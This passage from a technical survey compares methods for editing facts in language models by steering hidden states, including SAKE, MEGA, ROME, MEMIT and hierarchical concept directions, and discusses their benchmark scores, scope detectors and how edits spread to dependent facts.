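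Each layer passes its edited state on to the next, so the shifts add up. In the example above, if the state kept its length of 100 and no layer counteracted the change, ten layers would shift it by 95, so β has to be small. To make the smallest GPT-2 place Shanghai in France, *Basic usage* sets the coefficient to 1.0 when editing one layer and to 0.1 when editing all 12, which makes the total shift about the same.

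Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the method to hierarchies such as cities, countries and continents. They also measured what happens in Llama 3.1 8B when the edit covers only some of the 32 layers:

| Layers edited | Causality score |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 40% |
| 12 to 21 | 4% |
| 21 to 30 | 0.2% |

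The three partial edits each covered ten layers with the same coefficient, so the differences in their results come from depth rather than the number of layers. Sakata and colleagues learned the directions from subject states at layer 12, but adding them from layer 12 to layer 21 did almost nothing, probably because layer 12 was already too late to start. The result for layers 1 to 10 also suggests that a direction learned at layer 12 has roughly the same meaning several layers earlier. The method depends on this because it adds the same vector at every layer it edits.

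### Comparison with probes and averages

Chanin and colleagues tested the method on 39 of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected, leaving out those in which every subject has its own object. They used five random splits of the facts, each with half for training and half for testing. The training prompts included four worked examples, while the test prompts had none and were worded differently.

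The researchers compared their directions with two simpler kinds. One came from a support vector machine (SVM), a linear probe that separates two groups, such as French cities and all others, by the widest possible margin. The other was the average hidden state of the subjects that share an answer. The researchers also tried a version of their method that used the final layer and only the object's first token, as Hernandez and colleagues did.

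| Source of the directions | Llama 2 7B: classification | Llama 2 7B: edits | GPT-J: classification | GPT-J: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average hidden state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The inverted map gave the best edits in both models, and its advantage over the SVM was statistically significant in all five splits. Stopping at an earlier layer and using all of the object's tokens improved classification but not editing, where the version closest to that of Hernandez and colleagues did just as well on average.

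These scores are averages over relations, so a relation with a handful of test edits counts as much as one with hundreds. When Chanin and colleagues pooled all the edits in GPT-J, about 72% succeeded, compared with 57% for the SVM.

One reason to expect probes to do badly at editing is that they are built to read a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a probe a filter, meaning the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. It calls a difference of means a pattern, meaning the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

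For example, suppose hidden states have two entries. The first is 1 for French cities and 0 for others, plus random noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes the noise. But French cities differ from the others only in the first entry, so the pattern is (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to a state would also change the second entry, which doesn't depend on whether the city is French.

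Liu's probes for medical errors had very different directions from the mean differences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found the same for 150 probes, whose median cosine similarity with the mean differences was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes' weights also varied more with the training questions than the mean differences did.

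Chanin and colleagues found that an SVM makes better edits than averages do. This account predicts the opposite, since subtracting one average from another gives roughly a difference of means. The size of the step may be part of the reason. Jorgensen and colleagues showed that nearly all hidden states share a large component. The averages for French and German cities therefore point in almost the same direction. If their cosine were 0.95, their difference would have a length of only 0.32. With β at 0.075, the edit would then move the state by 2.4 instead of 9.5.

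Chanin et al. and Sakata et al. both report one β per model rather than one per kind of direction, so the averaged directions may have been added too weakly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions more fairly by scaling them all to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The ranking of the two simpler methods does turn out to be unstable. Sakata and colleagues repeated the comparison on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with two kinds of prompt. These are the average scores for edits:

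| Model and prompt | Inverted map | SVM | Average hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 56% | 35% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence to complete | 80% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, sentence to complete | 72% | 36% | 54% |

On sentence completion, Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the same scores as Llama 2 7B had two years earlier. All three methods did much worse on multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3 8B, the averages beat the SVM. The inverted map came first each time, so its advantage is well supported, although part of its lead over the averages could come from the size of the step.

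### Rank, examples and layers

Chanin and colleagues got the best results in Llama 2 7B when they kept about 200 of a possible 4,096 singular values, and much worse results with a full inverse. Sakata and colleagues found that results in Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 150 to 250. A full inverse would magnify small errors and preserve more of what makes each city different. Chanin and colleagues suspect that the directions work for new subjects because of the low rank.

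Chanin and colleagues found that, when they fitted a map on a single example, edits worked better if the example had a different answer from the direction they wanted. Edits succeeded 70% of the time with a different answer and 31% of the time with the same answer, such as a French city for the direction "located in France". They did not expect this result. They suggest that examples with other answers may have a regularising effect, but say that they don't yet understand it.

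The algebra offers a possible explanation. With a single example s₀ whose object state is o₀, the matrix W is the Jacobian J at that example, and b is o₀ − Js₀. Applying the inverse to an object state o for France then gives

J†(o − b) = J†(o − o₀) + J†Js₀

If s₀ is Kyoto, the first term contains the difference between France and Japan. If s₀ is Lyon, o and o₀ both represent France, so the first term is close to zero. The rest is a filtered copy of Lyon's own hidden state, which contains nothing that distinguishes France from other countries.

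The best layer for the subject depends on whether the directions are used for editing or classification. Chanin and colleagues tried layers 10 to 21 in Llama 2 7B. Edits worked best with directions from the earlier layers, while classification improved until about layer 19 and then quickly got worse. GPT-J showed the same trade-off. Early layers hold fewer facts about the subject. The main results, which use layer 17 for the subject, are therefore a compromise. Chanin and colleagues suggest that combining directions from several layers might avoid this trade-off.

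### What counts as a successful edit

All of these scores use the looser rule for success, under which the new object only has to become more probable than the old one. For an object of several tokens, such as "Costa Rica", Chanin and colleagues use the probability of its least likely token, so that long names are not at a disadvantage.

They describe Hernandez and colleagues' test in the same terms, but that test was stricter because it required the new object to rank first. The 84% for GPT-J therefore can't be treated as an improvement on the earlier causality scores.

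The choice of rule can change the score a great deal. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) scores the same weight edits under both rules. After 1,000 ROME edits to Llama 2 7B, the new object ranked above the old one 48% of the time and was the top prediction 0% of the time. The edits had wrecked the model, and a model that produces nonsense will rank either of two words higher about half the time. MEMIT, a related method, left the model in much better condition, but its score on paraphrases still fell from 93% under the looser rule to 70% under the stricter one.

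Random damage does not explain the results for concept directions. When Sakata and colleagues replaced each difference between two directions with a random vector of the same length, the causality score in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56% to 0.1%.

In a separate set of multiple-choice questions, the new object was the top-ranked option only 31 to 38% of the time after the edit, depending on the model, up from about 1% before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average rank improved from 4.9 to just 3.1.

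When an edit failed, the original answer usually still ranked first. This was true of 83% of the 2,635 failures that Sakata and colleagues examined in Llama 3.1 8B, which included some on questions about broader categories such as continents. A larger coefficient might make some of these edits succeed but do more damage elsewhere.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule. The model generates up to 50 tokens, and the text must include the new object and never mention the old one. This catches outputs the other two rules miss, which begin with the new answer and then return to the old one, such as "Paris is in Germany, the largest city in France."

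### Effects on other subjects

The swap adds nearly the same vector whatever the subject is. Chanin and colleagues limit it to the last token of a subject the user names, so a sentence about another subject, such as Lyon, doesn't change unless someone applies the edit there too.

Sakata and colleagues took a vector for replacing one answer with another, such as France with Germany, and added it to subjects with a third answer, such as Japanese cities. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made 21% of previously correct answers wrong, so applying the edit to the wrong token will often do harm. The figure was 19% for SVM directions and 6% for averages, as one would expect if the averages made a smaller step.

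Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, let the hidden state determine the size of the step. If w_new and w_old are unit vectors for the two answers, their shift simplifies to

(h · w_old − h · w_new)(w_new − w_old)

Suppose the state for "Paris" measures 12 along the French direction and 2 along the German one, so the coefficient is 10. If the two directions are perpendicular, the edit swaps the two amounts, leaving 2 for France and 12 for Germany. For a Japanese city that measures about 2 along both, the coefficient is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing, whereas a fixed β‖h‖ would still change the state. But SUIT has to find its two directions by gradient descent for each edit, and it uses the result to change the model's weights, so its results don't show how well the idea would work as pure steering.

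### Which facts are out of reach

Building a direction for an answer requires at least one training example. For a country, this means a city that the model already correctly locates there, so a country founded after the training data ended would have no direction. The map, however, can work for answers it was not fitted on. Sakata and colleagues fitted maps for locations in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then used them successfully to build directions for Asia and Africa, though they still needed example places there.

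The tests also assume that each subject has only one object. For a person with two nationalities, subtracting one direction and adding another might leave the second nationality in place, and the scoring rule would not detect it.

Chanin and colleagues report no results for countries and their capitals. Each capital belongs to only one country, so there is no second country on which to test whether a direction learned from the first carries over. The omission doesn't mean that such edits would fail. Capitals were among the easiest edits in the earlier GPT-J experiments, so leaving them out probably lowers the average.

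A model can also guess correctly. If it has never seen anything about a small town called Saint-Martin, it might still place the town in France because of its name. Filtering out wrong answers doesn't remove these correct guesses, and a direction averaged over many such towns would partly represent French spelling. Adding that direction to the activations for "Berlin" might then change the model's representation of the name's spelling more than where it locates the city.

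The edit can only work if the model uses the subject's hidden state to produce its answer. Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear probes could recover answers from this state in all five pretrained models they tested, and more easily in the middle and late layers than at the input. But when Sakata and colleagues tested Qwen3 14B on multiple-choice questions, their directions identified the right answer 74% of the time, while edits using those directions succeeded only 35% of the time. In Llama 3 models, they found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant lowered edit success by 7 to 10 percentage points but classification accuracy by only 4 to 5.

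The edit may also fail if the prompt itself states that Paris is in France, because attention can copy the answer from there.

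## How well do vectors from contrasting prompts edit a fact?

Chanin and colleagues built a direction for "located in Germany" from cities that the model already placed in Germany. Contrasting prompts don't require such examples, because a prompt can name any new object, including one that appeared after training ended. SAKE, a method by Scialanga and colleagues, uses contrasting prompts and fits an affine map to hidden states from two sets of them. Their experiments also tested plain difference vectors as baselines. On GPT-2 XL, the plain vectors changed the answer for 85% of edit prompts but for only about a third of their paraphrases.

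### Collecting the hidden states

For each edit, a language model such as GPT-4 writes about 100 paraphrases of the edit prompt, each ending just before the object. For an edit about Paris, one paraphrase might be "Paris is a city in the country of". Scialanga and colleagues run the model they want to edit on every paraphrase and record the final hidden state at the last token as a source state.

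They then run the same paraphrases preceded by an instruction not to mention France and to repeat a sentence that places Paris in Germany. The model now tends to continue the paraphrase with "Germany", and its final hidden states are used as the target states.

The model copies the word "Germany" from the instruction without representing Paris as being in Germany. This distinction hardly matters for the next word, because the output depends only on the final hidden state, and a state that produces "Germany" after one prompt will produce it after any other. But an edit to that state leaves no later layers to compute what else would follow from Paris being in Germany.

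The method doesn't need all 100 paraphrases. With 50, it reached 92% accuracy and 84% generality on the first 150 CounterFact edits.

### From one pair to an affine map

The simplest edit applies the method of Turner and colleagues to a fact, adding the difference between the target and source states from a single pair of prompts. A slightly more elaborate edit uses the averages of the two sets, μ_s for the source and μ_t for the target:

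h becomes h + (μ_t − μ_s)

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that, of all the affine maps that give the source states the same average as the target states, adding this mean difference moves the source states least, measured by squared distance. Once the averages agree, no linear probe can distinguish the two sets better than chance.

The sets can still differ in how widely they spread, and in which directions. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second map, which matches the covariances as well as the averages:

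m(h) = Ah + b

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

b = μ_t − Aμ_s

Here Σ_s and Σ_t are the covariance matrices of the source and target states. If both sets follow normal distributions, this map also turns the source distribution into the target distribution with the smallest average squared change to the states, a standard result in optimal transport. Singh and colleagues used the two maps to reduce toxic text and bias. SAKE uses the second map to edit facts.

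In one dimension, A is just the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Suppose that the source states have mean 0 and variance 1, and the target states have mean 4 and variance 0.25. The mean difference is 4, so it moves a state at 2 to 6. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so A is 0.5 and b is 4, and the map moves the same state to

0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5

The original state was two standard deviations above the source average, and 5 is two standard deviations above the target average. Adding the mean difference puts the state four standard deviations above the target average, where real target states hardly ever occur.

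For a fact, the single dimension could be Germany's lead over France. Suppose France leads by 4 points on average across the source prompts, with a standard deviation of 3, and Germany leads by 4 on average across the target prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the mean difference raises Germany's lead by 8 points on every prompt, so France still leads by 2 on a paraphrase where it led by 10. That paraphrase is two standard deviations below the source average, so the map moves it to two standard deviations below the target average, where Germany leads by 2. If the target states vary less than the source states, the map can therefore change answers on paraphrases where the old object was unusually strong.

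Real hidden states are harder to fit. Singh and colleagues assume that the states vary in every direction, but 100 states can vary in at most 99 directions, and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. The software that SAKE uses, PythonOT's *ot.gaussian*, deals with this by adding a small constant ε to the diagonals of both covariance matrices. In one dimension, this gives

A = √((target variance + ε) / (source variance + ε))

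If neither set varies in some direction, A is 1 there and the map only adds the mean difference. If the target states have a variance of 1 in a direction where the source states don't vary, and ε is 0.01 (the value Scialanga and colleagues chose for GPT-2 XL), A is about 10. The map would then multiply any small deviation of a new prompt in that direction by about ten. Scialanga and colleagues warn that mapping prompts from outside the source set could have unpredictable results.

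### Scores on CounterFact

These are the results for the first 2,000 edits, in percent:

| Method | GPT-2 XL: accuracy | Generality | Specificity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt pair | 85.0 | 29.8 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 33.7 | 81.5 |
| Mean difference | 85.1 | 35.5 | – | 91.1 | 40.7 | – |
| Affine map (SAKE) | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
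| ROME | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 99.95 | 68.2 | 93.5 |

Averaging over about 100 paraphrases instead of using one pair raised generality by only 6 or 7 points, so the quirks of a single pair were not the main problem. The affine map added another 49 points on GPT-2 XL and 41 on Llama 2. It beat ROME on paraphrases in both models, but ROME was slightly more accurate on the edit prompt and clearly more specific on Llama 2.

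The comparison may understate how well the mean difference can work, because Scialanga and colleagues added it with a coefficient of 1. At the last layer, a large enough coefficient makes the top word whichever one gains most from the vector, regardless of the prompt. If that word is "Germany", the model would then produce it on every paraphrase. The scores therefore show that the mean difference is too weak with a coefficient of 1, but a constant vector might do much better with a tuned coefficient.

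### Two-step questions

For the RippleEdits questions, Scialanga and colleagues added some consequences of each edit to the prompts. For Paris, these might include "The capital of the country that Paris is in is", with Berlin as the new answer. They used about 50 consequences per edit for Llama 2 and 10 for GPT-2 XL, where they added slightly altered copies of the hidden states to get more examples.

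On GPT-2 XL, the mean difference was almost as good as the map. It scored 48% on Compositionality I (the capital of the country that Paris is in) and 32% on Compositionality II (the country of the city where the Louvre stands). The map scored 50% and 33%, and ROME scored 39% and 17%. This is surprising given the CounterFact results. A single vector may handle both kinds of prompt because it is averaged over both, so it raises the scores of "Germany" and "Berlin" together. The words "the capital of" already favour cities, which could be enough to put "Berlin" above "Germany".

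On Llama 2, the map scored 44% on Compositionality I, compared with 21% for the mean difference and 28% for ROME. All three did poorly on Compositionality II, where the map scored 28%, the mean difference 21% and ROME 8%.

Extra prompts about consequences don't help every editing method. When Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT 10 of them, it scored 21% on Compositionality I in GPT-2 XL, well below ROME's score without any.

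### What the scope detector contributes

A constant vector at the last layer can't edit Paris without also editing Lyon, so SAKE relies on its scope detector, which applies the edit only to prompts close enough to the centre of the edit's own prompts. Scialanga and colleagues set the distance threshold to 6.75 for CounterFact, and to 5.5 and 5.3 for the two models on RippleEdits. If a paraphrase about Paris is at distance 5 and "Lyon is in the country of" is at 7, a threshold of 6.75 applies the edit only to the paraphrase. A threshold of 7.5 would edit Lyon too, and a threshold of 4 would miss the paraphrase.

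On GPT-2 XL, the baseline with one prompt pair has far lower generality than the map, but its specificity is within two points of the map's, probably because both use the same detector.

Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence, having put the same kind of detector in front of many different edits. On Llama 2, they tried eight variants whose accuracy ranged from 0% to 99%, and every one had a specificity of 88.8%. The most likely explanation is that the detector wrongly let through 11.2% of the unrelated prompts and that each variant changed the answer to all of them. The variants that never produced the new object would have changed those answers to something else. On GPT-2 XL, edits that did almost nothing had a specificity near 100%, while the most effective ones all had 87.1%. If this explanation is right, the detector supplied all of the specificity, and the edits themselves were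 as likely to change an answer about Lyon as one about Paris.

The detector probably limits generality too. On GPT-2 XL, the best variants reached 92.5% on paraphrases for three ranges of layers. The detector may have rejected the remaining 7.5%.

ROME has no detector, so its specificity of 83% and 93% comes from the edit itself. In-context editing also lacks a detector, which lowers its specificity. Cao and colleagues tested a version called IKE, which puts the new fact and 16 worked examples before every prompt. Its specificity was 17% on GPT-2 XL and 34% on Llama 2. Adding that text only when the detector fires would leave the model's output unchanged on at least 87% of the unrelated prompts. A fair comparison would use the detector with both methods or with neither.

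CounterFact's unrelated prompts are also fairly easy to reject, because they name a different subject. Questions about another relation of the edited subject, such as which river flows through Paris, are harder. On RippleEdits questions of this kind, SAKE preserved the right answer only 57% of the time with Llama 2.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, had the same trouble with an editor called INLAY. (This is a different Singh from the one who co-wrote *Representation Surgery*.) INLAY, which is about the simplest possible last-layer edit, stores the new answer in a table and raises the score of the answer's next token when a question seems to match. In one test, its detector fired on 97% of the questions it should have ignored. A check on the relation lowered this to 67%. On the RippleEdits questions whose answers should have stayed the same,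 GPT-J was correct 17% of the time without INLAY and 5% with it.

Singh also argues that a good detector can't improve scores on the usual benchmarks. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, Singh tried reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text and leaving the model alone. Every question concerned an edited fact, so leaving the model alone was never the only option that worked, and a rule that always applied an edit did exactly as well as a perfect detector would have. When Singh deleted the relevant edit for half of the questions, 52 questions could be answered correctly only by leaving the model alone. The objection is weaker for SAKE's results, because CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which Singh's questions did not include, require a detector to withhold the edit.

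### Prompts that cast doubt on the edit

SAKE's most striking results come from prompts that argue with the model. One kind gives the new answer, protests that it can't be right and asks for the correct one. The other insists on the old fact, adds an apology for the confusion and asks the model to reconsider. Scialanga and colleagues tested 150 edits and counted how often the model still gave the new object:

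| Method | GPT-2 XL: protest | GPT-2 XL: old fact restated | Llama 2 7B: protest | Llama 2 7B: old fact restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map (SAKE) | 99% | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| One prompt pair | 82% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| ROME | 33% | 14% | 1% | 23% |
| New fact in the prompt | 4% | 3% | 0% | 4% |

This robustness is unsurprising because the edit moves the final hidden state towards "Germany" after the model has processed the whole argument. With ROME or a new fact in the prompt, later text can still influence the answer after the edit has taken effect. The detector has to recognise these long prompts as relevant, but it should help that they contain the original edit prompt word for word.

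The test is also much easier for steering than it looks. With one prompt pair, GPT-2 XL gave the new object after 30% of ordinary paraphrases but 82% of the protests. Both kinds of doubtful prompt mention the new object, so weak steering may be enough to make the model repeat it. In one test by Cao and colleagues, editing a single layer of GPT-2 XL produced the new object for 17% of plain edit prompts and for every protest. On Llama 2, two variants with at most 1% accuracy scored between 25% and 61% on the doubtful prompts.

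So a high score here doesn't mean the new fact is more firmly established in the model. A high score is also a drawback if the edit is wrong, because the model will repeat its answer to a user who objects with good reason.

### Where successful edits take effect

Cao and colleagues looked for a better place to steer than the last layer. They first examined models edited by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE, to see which parts of the model had changed their contribution to the answer. For an attention or MLP output c and the residual stream h just before it, the contribution to a word y is

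C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

where p is the probability the word would have if the model stopped there and computed its output. If the probability of "Germany" rises from 2% to 4% when one layer adds its attention output, that output contributes log 2, or about 0.69. They computed C before and after each edit and took the difference. For each editor, they used about 50 edits that succeeded and 50 that failed.

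After successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most to raise the new object, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together lowered the old one. MLPs helped little to raise the new object in GPT-2 XL and modestly in Llama 2. The pattern was similar for all four editors, even though ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights.

That fits Geva and colleagues' outline of how models recall facts. Cao and colleagues measured contributions at the last token, while ROME is meant to change what an MLP adds at the subject. If "Paris" now carries German attributes, attention has to bring them to the last token, so the contribution measured there would be attention's. The analysis shows how a new answer reaches the last token, but not that attention is the best place to insert one. The method is also only observational, and its estimates are least reliable in early layers.

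### Steering the middle and late layers

MEGA, the method they built on this analysis, keeps SAKE's contrasting prompts, affine map and detector. It applies the map across a range of layers, to the hidden state after attention has added its output and before the MLP has. Before fitting the map, it uses principal component analysis to reduce each state to the 512 dimensions along which the states vary most.

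Cao and colleagues compared this with steering only the attention output or only the MLP output. These are accuracies on 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, whose layers run from 0 to 47:

| Layers edited | State after attention | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 0 to 25 | 22% | 18% | 1% |
| 15 to 40 | 99% | 98% | 3% |
| 31 to 47 | 100% | 23% | 2% |

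The results for editing attention alone support the attribution analysis. Those edits worked when they covered layers 15 to 40 and mostly failed at earlier or later layers. But MEGA edits the state after attention, where targeting the middle layers made no difference. Steering layers 31 to 47 gave the same average over the five CounterFact scores as steering layers 15 to 40 (95.8%).

MEGA improved on SAKE. On GPT-2 XL, generality rose from 85% to 93%, which is about 18 more of the 240 paraphrases, and specificity rose from 83% to 87%. The gain in generality could come from editing many layers instead of one, or from reducing the dimensions. The gain in specificity may simply come from the detector threshold, which was 6.5 for MEGA and 6.75 in the original SAKE. If Cao and colleagues ran SAKE at its original setting, its detector would have admitted more unrelated prompts.

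On Llama 2, the scores for the same 120 edits were:

| Method | Accuracy | Generality | Specificity | Protest | Old fact restated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA | 99% | 91% | 89% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| SAKE | 98% | 83% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 83% | 94% | 12% | 54% | 69% |
| ROME | 100% | 81% | 91% | 3% | 41% | 63% |
| IKE | 100% | 89% | 34% | 0% | 5% | 46% |

MEGA's large lead over the weight editors comes almost entirely from the two doubt scores. Averaged over only accuracy, generality and specificity, MEGA scores 93%, MEMIT 92%, ROME 91% and SAKE 88%. These averages are probably a better guide to how the methods compare, because the doubtful prompts are so easy for steering.

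### Scores on RippleEdits

The advantage disappears on Llama 2 in the 120 RippleEdits edits that Cao and colleagues tested:

| Method | Accuracy | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity | Aliases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99% | 20% | 4% | 53% | 73% | 50% |
| MEMIT | 98% | 18% | 3% | 41% | 79% | 48% |
| MEGA | 82% | 7% | 25% | 33% | 64% | 42% |
| SAKE | 47% | 13% | 24% | 48% | 63% | 39% |
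| IKE | 93% | 6% | 0% | 86% | 5% | 38% |

ROME beat MEGA on everything except Compositionality II. On GPT-2 XL, MEGA and SAKE both averaged 50% and ROME 40%.

On RippleEdits, SAKE's edits succeeded only 47% of the time on Llama 2 and 45% on GPT-2 XL, compared with 98% or more on CounterFact. Scialanga and colleagues' RippleEdits table has no accuracy column, so readers of their paper would not notice this. Scores that leave out failed edits can hide how often edits fail. In an extreme case, steering the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL succeeded on only two of 120 edits (2%) but scored 100% on aliases.

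It also seems less clear here which activations to steer. On GPT-2 XL, editing the whole residual stream at layers 15 to 40 averaged 56%, above MEGA's 50%. Cao and colleagues kept the version after attention because it matched their analysis best. Some of these scores rest on few questions, though. Every Compositionality II score for GPT-2 XL is a multiple of 5 points, as one would expect from about 20 questions.

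### Where the two papers disagree

The two papers agree closely about SAKE on CounterFact. Its accuracy, generality and specificity differ by two points or less in both models, even though one paper used 2,000 edits and the other 120. Other scores for the same method on the same model are far apart:

| Method, model and test | SAKE paper, 2025 | MEGA paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL, CounterFact specificity | 67% | 99% |
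| MEMIT, Llama 2, CounterFact accuracy | 74% | 100% |
| ROME, Llama 2, aliases | 48% | 73% |
| ROME, Llama 2, relation specificity | 30% | 53% |
| SAKE, Llama 2, Compositionality I | 44% | 13% |

MEMIT probably scored lower in the SAKE paper because Scialanga and colleagues made all of its edits at once before testing the model, while Cao and colleagues restored the weights after every edit. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how MEMIT compares with SAKE on a single fact.

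SAKE's own drop on Llama 2 may come from the training prompts. The 2025 experiments used about 50 consequences for each edit, whereas the 2026 paper describes 10, padded with noise. If that is the reason, SAKE's score on two-step questions depends heavily on how many consequences someone writes in advance. The 2026 subset also favoured edits with two-step questions.

The differences in ROME's results are harder to explain. Both papers ran it with EasyEdit, a software library whose developers fixed bugs in its versions of ROME and MEMIT in November 2024 and added a second way of scoring edits in March 2025. Singh also found that, with one setting, EasyEdit restores the original weights before returning the model, so any text generated afterward comes from the unedited model. Cao and colleagues used that setting, but they seem to have avoided the problem, because an unedited model would be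 very unlikely to give the new object for 73% of aliases.

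## Do the facts that depend on an edited fact change too?

If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, a consistent model should also place the city in Western Europe and Europe. If the edit moves Tokyo to China instead, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested both kinds of edit with difference vectors. Edits to distant countries changed the models' answers about the continent more often than their answers about the country, which suggests that the models don't infer the continent from the edited country.

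### Directions for each level of a hierarchy

Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, builds a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan" or "part of Asia", in the same way as Chanin and colleagues do, but it fits a separate map for each step up the hierarchy in each subject area. Places have three steps, from cities to countries, countries to regions, and regions to continents. Research topics also have three. People, organisations and organisms have two each (for example, Lionel Messi is a soccer player, and soccer players are athletes), so each model needs 12 maps in total.

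Sakata and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and kept only the facts each model got right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left about 25,000 places at the lowest level. The test places were all in Asia and Africa, outside the branches used for training. When the researchers shuffled the correct parents among test items at the same level, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at identifying an item's parent fell from 75% to 0.7%, so the directions do more than distinguish countries from continents.

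Direct edits in the same model succeeded 56% of the time on average, but success varied widely between subject areas. On facts that all four models knew, edits to research topics succeeded only 12 to 19% of the time. Edits also had weak effects on Qwen3 14B in other areas. Its directions identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but edits using those directions succeeded only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent for 75% of organisms, and edits succeeded 53% of the time.

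Edits also rarely transferred between areas, even though a map trained on one area often gave directions that could identify parents in another. For some pairs of areas, the edits almost never worked. With one map for all areas and levels, the causality score in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56% to 36%, while accuracy at identifying parents fell only from 75% to 66%.

No single "part of" direction works for both cities and animals, but the hierarchies in different areas seem to have similar internal layouts. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of the sets of directions by tracking how groups of points merge and loops form as balls around the points grow. The average distance between the shapes was 1.88 for two hierarchies, and 4.87 for a hierarchy and either random vectors or nouns from ordinary text.

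### Countries, regions and continents

To test dependent facts, Sakata and colleagues changed only a place's country. They added the vector for the new country minus the one for the old country, and then asked separately about the country, the region and the continent. Each prompt began with eight worked examples that showed which level it was asking about. These are the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B:

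| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

In one successful case, an edit changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, although the vector came only from the directions for the two countries.

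An answer counted as changed if the new label scored above the old one, but as kept only if the right label ranked first among all the options. Without an edit, the new label scored above the old one close to 0% of the time in most tests and never more than 23%, so the edits caused most of the changes. The models also made some mistakes before the edit, so the edits don't account for all of the 15% of answers that weren't kept. Directions made from average hidden states kept 86 to 87% of the answers in the same tests but changed the continent only 35% of the time.

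The 63% and 30% in the last row of the table can't come from consistent edits alone. For at least 33% of the places, the model now preferred the new continent to the old one but still preferred the old country to the new one. It would have Tokyo in Japan and in Europe. The other models gave a similar pattern when the new country was on another continent:

| Model | Country changed | Region changed | Continent changed |
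|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 45% | 51% |

The result was even more extreme for facts about people. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits were meant to change both a person's occupation and its broader category, such as from soccer player and athlete to physicist and scientist. They changed the occupation for 1 of 28 people and the category for 20.

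Whether the continent should change too depends on the purpose of the edit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, includes a test called RAVEL, in which changing a city's country should leave the model's answers about its continent and language unchanged. By that standard, a model that placed Tokyo in Europe after an edit moved it to France would fail.

### Why the continent changes most often

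Suppose that a country's direction is a sum of what it shares with its continent, what it shares with its region, and what is particular to it:

Japan = Asia + Eastern Asia + (only Japan)

France = Europe + Western Europe + (only France)

The difference vector for moving Tokyo to France is then

France − Japan = (Europe − Asia) + (Western Europe − Eastern Asia) + (only France − only Japan)

For a move to China, the shared parts cancel:

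China − Japan = only China − only Japan

This would explain both results. The vector for France contains a change of continent, so the model can start answering "Europe" without first inferring that Tokyo is in France. The vector for China contains no such change, so the model still answers "Asia".

Park and others proposed a similar geometry, in which the direction for a broad concept is perpendicular to the differences between its members. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the directions need not be exactly perpendicular, and that the pattern follows from how often words appear near one another. In its analysis of WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, the directions with the most variation separated broad groups, and those with less variation separated narrower ones. If places are arranged the same way, the continental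 part of France − Japan is the largest, and adding the vector with a moderate coefficient could change the continent before the country.

The similarity between the old and new values also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, occupations changed 64% of the time when the new one was in the same broad category, and 4% when it wasn't. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the figures were 82% and 2%, so that model's weak response on organisms seems to depend on which new parent the researchers choose. Before the edit, the models probably assign a higher probability to similar alternatives, so the vector has a smaller gap to overcome.

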